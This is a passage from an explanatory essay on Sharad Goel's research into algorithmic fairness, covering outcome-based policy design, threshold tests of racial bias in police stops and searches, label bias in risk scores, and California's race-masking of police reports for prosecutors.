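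These results still give Goel an argument that the impossibility theorems could not. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022), the earlier paper by Nilforoshan and colleagues, points out that the newer results concern a conflict between fairness definitions and social welfare, not just among the definitions themselves.

### Choosing policies by their consequences

Goel and his co-authors propose deciding which outcomes are desirable and then looking for the policy that best achieves them. *Learning to Be Fair* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2021) applies this approach to free rides to court. Americans who miss a court date can face arrest and weeks or months in jail, and some miss it because they lack transport. A public defender's office could spend its budget on rides for the clients whose chance of appearing would increase most per dollar.

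In Santa Clara County, California, that would favour people who live near the courthouse, because their rides are cheap. Vietnamese clients tend to live farther away. Using records from 22,283 cases, and assuming that rides cost $5 a mile and that everyone who gets one attends court, the authors estimated that an $80,000 budget would provide $7.40 per white client but only $5.38 per Vietnamese client.

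Their method includes a penalty for such gaps. The utility of a policy is

U = average value of the outcomes − Σ λ_g × |spending per person in group g − spending per person overall|,

where the sum runs over the groups and λ_g measures how much the policymaker dislikes a gap for group g. If every λ_g is zero, only the outcomes count, while very large values force equal spending. A computer can find the best policy within the budget in a second or two, even with 1,000 kinds of client.

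Chohlas-Wood and colleagues asked 136 Americans, matched to the census by sex, age and ethnicity, how they would balance these goals. Respondents imagined a jurisdiction with equal numbers of black and white residents, in which black residents live farther from the courthouse. The vast majority would give more rides to black clients even if somewhat fewer people avoided jail as a result. Democrats and Republicans both gave black clients about 50% of the rides on average, but answers varied widely within each party.

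The authors conclude that universal rules may not reflect what people want. The average answer complicates that conclusion, because giving half the rides to half the population is demographic parity. Many individuals would choose something else, but the poll does not show that parity would be a bad compromise.

Koenecke, Giannella and colleagues (2023), in *Popular Support for Balancing Equity and Efficiency in Resource Allocation*, studied a trade-off that an actual service faced. GetCalFresh helps Californians apply for food stamps and finds many applicants through Google ads. About 23% of adults below the poverty line in San Diego County mainly speak Spanish, but Spanish speakers submitted only about 7% of the applications that came from its default advertising. Spanish ads cost 1.4 or 3.8 times as much per application, depending on the bidding method. With the more expensive method, the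 authors estimated what GetCalFresh's daily budget of about $400 would achieve:

| Share of budget for Spanish ads | Applications from English speakers | Applications from Spanish speakers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 36 | 3 | 39 |
| 20% | 30 | 5 | 35 |
| 100% | 7 | 13 | 20 |

On these figures, raising the Spanish-speaking share to 23% would take about two fifths of the budget and reduce the total from 39 applications a day to about 31.

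Koenecke and colleagues surveyed 1,532 Republicans and Democrats. They randomly assigned each person to one of five cost ratios and asked them to choose between pairs of advertising strategies. Respondents generally accepted fewer enrolments overall in return for enrolling more Spanish speakers, and this held across age, gender, race and party.

Both surveys are good evidence that many Americans would give up some efficiency for equity when a public program hands out a benefit. They are much weaker evidence about bail, where judges weigh one person's freedom against another's safety. Neither survey specifically sampled the people who would get the rides or the food stamps.

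### Who chooses the goals?

Chohlas-Wood and colleagues write that they adopt the preferences of a social planner, so Kasy's objection about whose interests count applies to their method too. A bank could set λ to zero and call the result optimal. Surveys give more people a say, but someone still has to choose the questions, the goals and the groups. Averaging everyone's answers can also override a minority's preferences on an issue that mostly affects them.

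Corbett-Davies and colleagues suggest adapting the democratic processes that governments use to make laws. They admit that judging each policy by its consequences is hard and does not scale easily. Formal definitions have the practical advantage that a regulator can check error rates with little knowledge of medicine or lending. But a regulator who requires equal error rates is also choosing among policies, and may never find out the downsides of that choice.

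Important consequences are also easy to leave out. *On Consequentialism and Fairness* (2020) highlights feedback loops in predictive policing, people changing their behaviour to exploit a policy, and delayed effects. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues focus on immediate effects, although they write that their approach could in theory include later ones.

### Is fairness also about process?

Some people think it is wrong to judge a person by race even when doing so leads to better outcomes. Corbett-Davies and colleagues accept that one might hold this view on principle, or because fair procedures build trust and so improve outcomes later. But they note that researchers often have not explained the ethical basis of their mathematical definitions. This criticism is fair for many of the definitions, but it does not refute the principle that judging people by race is wrong.

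Bothmann, Peters and Bischl (2022), in *What Is Fairness?*, offer an ethical basis for a causal definition. They start from Aristotle's idea that equals deserve equal treatment and unequals unequal treatment, and argue that society must decide in which respects people count as equal. If ethnicity affects reoffending through education and place of residence, society may take responsibility for those effects. A court would then judge defendants by their estimated risk in a fictitious world where ethnicity has no causal effects.

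Bothmann and colleagues agree with Goel that fairness requires accurate predictions, but they want predictions that are accurate for the fictitious world. A court using these predictions would release some people whose actual risk is above the threshold, which would put the public at greater risk. Using such predictions for diabetes screening would be perverse, because patients need screening for the disease they may actually have. Their framework can avoid this problem because it lets society decide which attributes to protect for each task.

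American courts consider both process and outcomes. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled against a company that required a high school diploma for promotion. The requirement severely limited promotion for black employees and had little relation to job performance, so it was illegal whatever the company's motive. Under constitutional law, by contrast, courts mainly scrutinize decisions that explicitly use race.

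### What the 2023 Supreme Court ruling leaves lawful

In 2018, Corbett-Davies and Goel could cite some affirmative action programs as a lawful use of race to achieve equitable ends. In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Supreme Court barred colleges from explicitly considering race in admissions. Colleges may still consider what applicants write about how race has affected their lives and may seek economic or geographic diversity.

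The ruling makes the admissions example less relevant in practice. Policies on its frontier generally have a different threshold for each racial group, and the academic index uses race to predict graduation. American colleges cannot lawfully adopt such policies, so it matters little to them that such policies would outperform a causally fair one. They need to know which race-blind policies are best, which Theorem 17 does not show.

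Decision-makers who must ignore race can still use the general method with other goals, such as admitting more students from poor families or neglected regions. A public defender could aim for equal spending across neighbourhoods instead of racial groups. Such a policy is legally safer, unless a court regards the neighbourhoods as an obvious proxy for race.

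## What did Goel's work on policing and the courts find?

Police officers also act on estimates of risk, but nobody writes down how much suspicion they require before stopping or searching someone. Several of Goel's studies try to infer that threshold from what officers did and what they found.

### Stop-and-frisk in New York

Under stop-and-frisk, New York police briefly detained people on the street and often patted them down for weapons. The law requires "reasonable suspicion" for such a stop, more than a hunch but less than probable cause. In *Precinct or Prejudice?*, Goel, Rao and Shroff (2016) studied 2.9 million stops from 2008 to 2012, using the forms officers complete after each one. They focused on about 760,000 stops in which the officer suspected illegal possession of a weapon, because it is easy to check whether the officer found a weapon.

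Goel and his colleagues used stops for suspected weapon possession from 2009 and 2010 to build a statistical model that estimates the chance of finding a weapon from what the officer could know beforehand, such as the place, the time, the person's appearance and the reasons for suspicion. They applied the model to about 288,000 stops from the next two years. In 43% of these, the chance of finding a weapon was below 1%. Officers found weapons in 3% of the stops overall, and most of the weapons were knives.

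The hit rate, or share of stops that produced a weapon, was 2.5% for black people, 3.6% for Hispanic people and 11% for white people. Much of this gap arose because officers stopped people on weaker evidence in high-crime, mostly black and Hispanic areas, particularly in public housing. The white hit rate was 4.5 times the black hit rate across the city, but on average only twice the black rate within the same area.

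Location explained only part of the gap. The model estimated that the hit rate for stopped black people would have been 3.8% instead of 2.5% if they had been white and every other recorded detail had stayed the same. This suggests that officers also required less evidence to stop a black person. In public housing, however, the setting mattered more than race. Black people stopped there had a hit rate of 1%. The model estimated that the rate would have been 1.3% if they had been white, and 2% if officers had stopped them on the street instead.

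Goel and colleagues also used the model to design a better policy. The 6% of stops with the highest predicted chance of finding a weapon recovered half the weapons. Black people made up 61% of all weapon stops but 44% of the tenth with the highest predicted chance, so making only the stops most likely to find a weapon would also have narrowed the racial gap, without any fairness constraint. A rule simple enough to use on patrol did nearly as well, recovering half the weapons with 8% of stops. An officer would add three points for a suspicious object, one for a suspicious bulge and one for sights or sounds of crime, then compare the total with a threshold for the area.

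New York soon cut back the program after several court rulings against it. In the last four months of 2013, weapon stops were 88% lower than a year earlier and the hit rate had risen from 3% to 11%. The model's choices would have achieved 17%. These comparisons assume that the purpose of a stop is to find a weapon. If frequent stops also deter people from carrying weapons, cutting them would weaken that deterrent, an effect the study does not measure. The forms are also imperfect evidence because officers do not record every stop and may write down standard justifications afterwards.

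### How success rates can mislead

Comparing 2.5% with 3.8% is a version of the outcome test, in which a lower success rate for one group suggests that officers required less evidence against its members. The test is subject to the problem of inframarginality because a success rate is an average over everyone officers stopped or searched.

Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, give a hypothetical example in which white drivers have either a 1% or a 75% chance of carrying contraband, and black drivers have either a 1% or a 50% chance. Officers search everyone whose chance is at least 10%. Searches of white drivers succeed 75% of the time and searches of black drivers 50% of the time, so the outcome test indicates discrimination against black drivers even though officers apply the same standard to everyone.

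The outcome test can also miss real discrimination. Suppose officers search white drivers who have at least a 20% chance of carrying contraband, but search black drivers who have at least a 10% chance. Of 20 white drivers, ten have a 15% chance and ten have a 30% chance. Of 20 black drivers, ten have a 15% chance and ten have a 60% chance. Officers search only the ten riskier white drivers and find contraband 30% of the time. They search all 20 black drivers and find it 37.5% of the time. The test would suggest bias against white drivers, even though black drivers face the lower threshold.

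### How the threshold test works

Simoiu and colleagues developed the threshold test to estimate the standard itself. It assumes that each search decision has three steps:

1. The officer judges the probability p that a stopped driver has contraband. Among drivers of race r in department d, p follows a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 with mean φ_rd and a parameter λ_rd that controls its spread.
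2. The officer searches the driver if p is at least t_rd, the department's threshold for that race.
3. The search finds contraband with probability p.

The search rate is then the share of the curve above the threshold, and the hit rate is the average value of p in that part. For each race in each department, researchers observe these two rates but need to estimate three unknowns (φ_rd, λ_rd and t_rd), which means many combinations would fit the two rates.

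The solution is to assume that risk varies across departments in a regular way. Each curve combines a race component that is the same in every department with a department component that is the same for every race: φ_rd = logit⁻¹(φ_r + φ_d) and λ_rd = exp(λ_r + λ_d). With four groups and 100 departments, this reduces the number of unknowns from 1,200 to 606, fewer than the 800 observed rates. The thresholds can still differ by race and department, though the method pulls estimates based on little data towards the average for that race.

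The researchers applied the test to 4.5 million traffic stops by North Carolina's 100 largest local police departments between 2009 and 2014:

| Driver's race | Search rate | Hit rate | Estimated threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% | 32% | 15% |
| Black | 5.4% | 29% | 7% |
| Hispanic | 4.1% | 19% | 6% |
| Asian | 1.7% | 26% | 13% |

The hit rates for black and white drivers are close, but the estimated threshold for black drivers is less than half that for white drivers. Asian drivers have a lower hit rate than black drivers, yet their threshold is close to that of white drivers. In Raleigh, the outcome test suggests discrimination against white drivers, because 13% of searches of white drivers and 16% of searches of black drivers succeeded. But the estimated search threshold was lower for black drivers, a 6% chance of finding contraband compared with 9% for white drivers. One plausible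 explanation is that black drivers in Raleigh more often had contraband in plain view, which would raise their hit rate whatever the threshold.

The thresholds depend on the assumed shape of the risk curves, so they are less certain than the observed rates. Simoiu and colleagues checked the method by replacing race with the day of the week or the season, and it correctly found little difference. The racial gap also persisted when they restricted the data to searches that required probable cause. They could not check whether officers suspected more serious offences when searching black and Hispanic drivers, which might justify a lower threshold. *The Cross-Context Threshold Test* (2026) calls the method a leading way to identify unequal treatment in policing data.

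### Nearly 100 million traffic stops

In 2020, Goel and ten colleagues published a national study of about 95 million stops by 21 state patrols and 35 city police departments. They used public records requests to obtain the data, which cover 2011 to 2018, and released them for other researchers.

To study whom officers stop, Goel and his colleagues compared stops before and after dark. If officers stop some drivers because they are black, the black share of stopped drivers should fall after dark, when race is harder to see. Because traffic changes over the course of the day, they compared stops at the same time of day at different times of year. At 7 p.m., for example, it is often light in summer and dark in winter. NYU reported that in Texas, about 25% of drivers stopped just before sunset were black, compared with about 20% just after dusk.

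The main analysis used only the weeks around the spring and autumn clock changes, to limit seasonal differences in driving. After dark, the odds that a stopped driver was black fell by about 3% for state patrols and 4% for city police. The effect is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is far smaller than in the Texas example. The test may understate discrimination because street lights let officers see some drivers at night. Officers also notice broken tail lights more easily after dark, which could hide discrimination if black drivers' cars are more likely to have them. The test could overstate discrimination if darkness itself changes how different groups drive.

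The team applied the threshold test to searches in the places with enough data. In six cities, it estimated thresholds of 10% for white drivers, 5% for black drivers and 4.6% for Hispanic drivers. In eight state patrols, the figures were 20.9%, 16% and 13.9%.

The study also found that legalising recreational marijuana could reduce searches. After Colorado and Washington did so at the end of 2012, search rates fell for all three groups, while 12 states that had not done so saw no similar drop. In the following year, about a third fewer drivers in the two states went through a search that found nothing. But the estimated thresholds for searching black and Hispanic drivers were still lower than for white drivers.

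Equal thresholds would not make every stop worthwhile. *Identifying and Measuring Excessive and Discriminatory Policing*, which Goel wrote with Chohlas-Wood, Gerchick and others, compared the costs and benefits of stops in Nashville and New York. It found that the stops fell disproportionately on communities of colour without achieving their stated safety goals.

### The people missing from police records

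Police records generally leave out people whom officers saw but did not stop. Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020), in *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing*, argue that this can hide discrimination after a stop. Suppose officers stop 20 black people, half of whom behave threateningly, and ten white people, all of whom behave threateningly. They use force against five of the threatening black people, two of the other black people and four of the white people. The records show force in 35% of stops of black people and 40% of stops of white people. Officers therefore seem harsher towards white people, even though they used force against 50% of the threatening black people and 40% of the threatening white people.

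Knox and colleagues reanalysed New York data from 2003 to 2013. They estimated that 39% of the uses of force against black and Hispanic people were discriminatory, compared with 10% in an analysis that ignores bias in stops. The higher estimate depends on an assumption about how many stops were discriminatory, which they based on earlier research, including Goel's stop-and-frisk study. *Corrigendum*, by Knox, Lowe and Mummolo, later corrected a table of estimates that use this assumption.

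The objection is weaker against the comparison of stops before and after dark, which examines the decision to stop someone. Knox and colleagues themselves write that such designs greatly reduce the problem if the designs' assumptions hold. The objection is stronger against the threshold test, which starts with drivers whom officers have already stopped. The test may still measure the standard for searching those drivers, but it cannot measure the harm of stopping them unfairly.

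Gaebler, Cai, Goel and colleagues (2020) reply in *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination* that the problem is manageable when different people make successive decisions. For example, a police officer arrests someone, and a prosecutor then reads the file and decides whether to bring charges. Researchers can ask how the prosecutor's decision would change if the file described the same person as black instead of white. Among people arrested (M = 1), the average effect is E[Y(b) − Y(w) | M = 1], where Y(b) and Y(w) are the charging decisions under each description.

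Researchers can estimate this effect even if the arrests were discriminatory, provided they know every factor that influences the prosecutor and differs between the groups, and both groups include comparable cases. They can then compare charging rates among cases with the same facts and average the differences. In simulations, the method recovered the true effect when it included the police report and underestimated discrimination when it didn't.

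Gaebler and colleagues applied it to 25,918 felony arrests in a large American county. Prosecutors charged 51% of the black people arrested and 50% of the white people. Adjusted for the facts of each case, the rate for black people was 0.8 percentage points lower, though the margin of error included zero. This is reassuring about the prosecutors, but the method takes police arrests and reports as given, so it doesn't test for bias in them.

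In their reply, Gaebler and colleagues also concede that discrimination is hard to isolate when one officer makes both decisions, and they give police use of force as the main example. Knox and colleagues' most striking estimates are about force, so their objection largely holds there. Gaebler and colleagues have the better argument about charging.

### When an arrest stands in for a crime

Gaps in police records also affect the risk scores that courts use. A court wants to know whether a defendant will commit a crime, but developers usually train the score to predict arrests. This is label bias, a systematic mismatch between the outcome that matters and the outcome in the data. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) shows that when there is label bias, adding information to a score can make it worse.

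Suppose police make an arrest for half of all offences in a heavily policed neighbourhood and a tenth in a lightly policed one. Two past arrests then suggest about 4 offences for a person in the first neighbourhood and 20 for a person in the second. If each person's future offences fall halfway between their past number and an average of 8, the first will commit 6 and can expect 3 arrests, while the second will commit 14 and can expect 1.4. A model that uses neighbourhood will correctly predict more arrests for the person who commits fewer crimes. A model that uses only past arrests will give both people the same score, which is wrong but less misleading.

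The general rule is that developers should leave out a feature Z if, among people who are alike on the model's other inputs X, it is related to the recorded outcome Y′ in one direction and to the true outcome Y in the other. Formally, Cov(Y′, Z | X) and Cov(Y, Z | X) have opposite signs. The proof assumes that the model's prediction changes linearly with Z. If the recorded outcome differs from the true one only by random error unrelated to the inputs, adding information still helps.

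Developers can measure how neighbourhood relates to arrests, but they rarely know how it relates to crime, and they cannot learn this from arrest data alone. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues therefore took real arrest data and simulated the offences under different assumptions. Leaving out the neighbourhood improved the score if people arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to offend than similar people arrested elsewhere. Including it was better if they were sufficiently more likely to offend.

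The evidence from medicine is stronger because researchers can observe patients' later health. As Zanger-Tishler and colleagues recount, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied a commercial tool that used predicted medical costs to choose patients for extra care. Black patients were less likely to get a place than equally sick white patients, because unequal access to care had kept Black patients' costs lower. Obermeyer and colleagues recommended predicting a more direct measure of need.

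Zanger-Tishler and colleagues used the same data, also the source of the hospital example in the 2023 fairness paper, to test what a developer could do if costs were the only outcome available to predict. One model used all 150 available predictors. The other used 128 predictors of current health and left out past costs, race, sex and age. The smaller model found more patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases, and it enrolled more black patients, whatever the size of the program. The test removed past costs and demographic details together, so it does not show that removing race alone would help.

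These results qualify the advice to base decisions on the most accurate risk estimates available. More information reliably improves predictions of the recorded outcome, but a threshold policy depends on accurate predictions of the outcome that matters. Likewise, if black and white defendants with the same COMPAS score are arrested at similar rates, the score is calibrated for arrests, but the two groups may still have committed crimes at different rates.

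### Hiding race from prosecutors

In a field trial published in 2021, Goel, Alex Chohlas-Wood, Joe Nudell, Keniel Yao, Zhiyuan Lin and Julian Nyarko masked race in the police reports prosecutors used for real charging decisions. In 2022, California unanimously passed a law requiring all its prosecutors to make an initial charging decision from reports with race, names and skin colour removed.

In *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit*, Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood (2026) evaluated bc2, a free tool they developed for this task. It converts a report to text, then uses a large language model to find the narrative and remove clues to race. The model has to distinguish, for example, a black suspect from a black car. In early 2025, 29 of California's 58 counties said they used bc2, 17 said they used something else, five said they were not complying and seven did not answer. Prosecutors used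 bc2 in at least 119,030 cases that year.

After Bc2 redacted a sample of real police reports from across the United States, 3.3% of narratives still contained something the law requires prosecutors to hide. Bc2 also removes clues that the law doesn't require them to hide, such as addresses, neighbourhoods and hairstyles. This eliminated 43.1% of the information about race that remained after the required redactions, so a prosecutor might still guess a suspect's race from what was left.

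Walia and colleagues measured how well the tool hides race but did not test whether hiding it changes charging decisions. They describe the wider evidence on racial bias in charging as mixed. In the county that Gaebler and colleagues studied, prosecutors charged similar black and white suspects at about the same rate, so masking race there might change little on average. Masking could still guard against bias by individual prosecutors and increase public trust.

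Hiding race from a prosecutor is different from removing it from a risk model. The diabetes model used race to correct its estimates, and researchers could check the result against blood tests. A prosecutor decides whether the facts of a case justify a charge, and a suspect's race is not evidence that the suspect committed the crime. A developer can also set the weight that a model gives to race and measure the effect, but no one can control how a prosecutor uses race once it is visible, and it may influence the prosecutor unconsciously.

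Masking may, however, make police bias harder for prosecutors to detect. If an officer exaggerated a report because the suspect was black, a prosecutor who cannot see the suspect's race has one less reason to question it. California's procedure limits this risk because it applies only to the initial charging decision.
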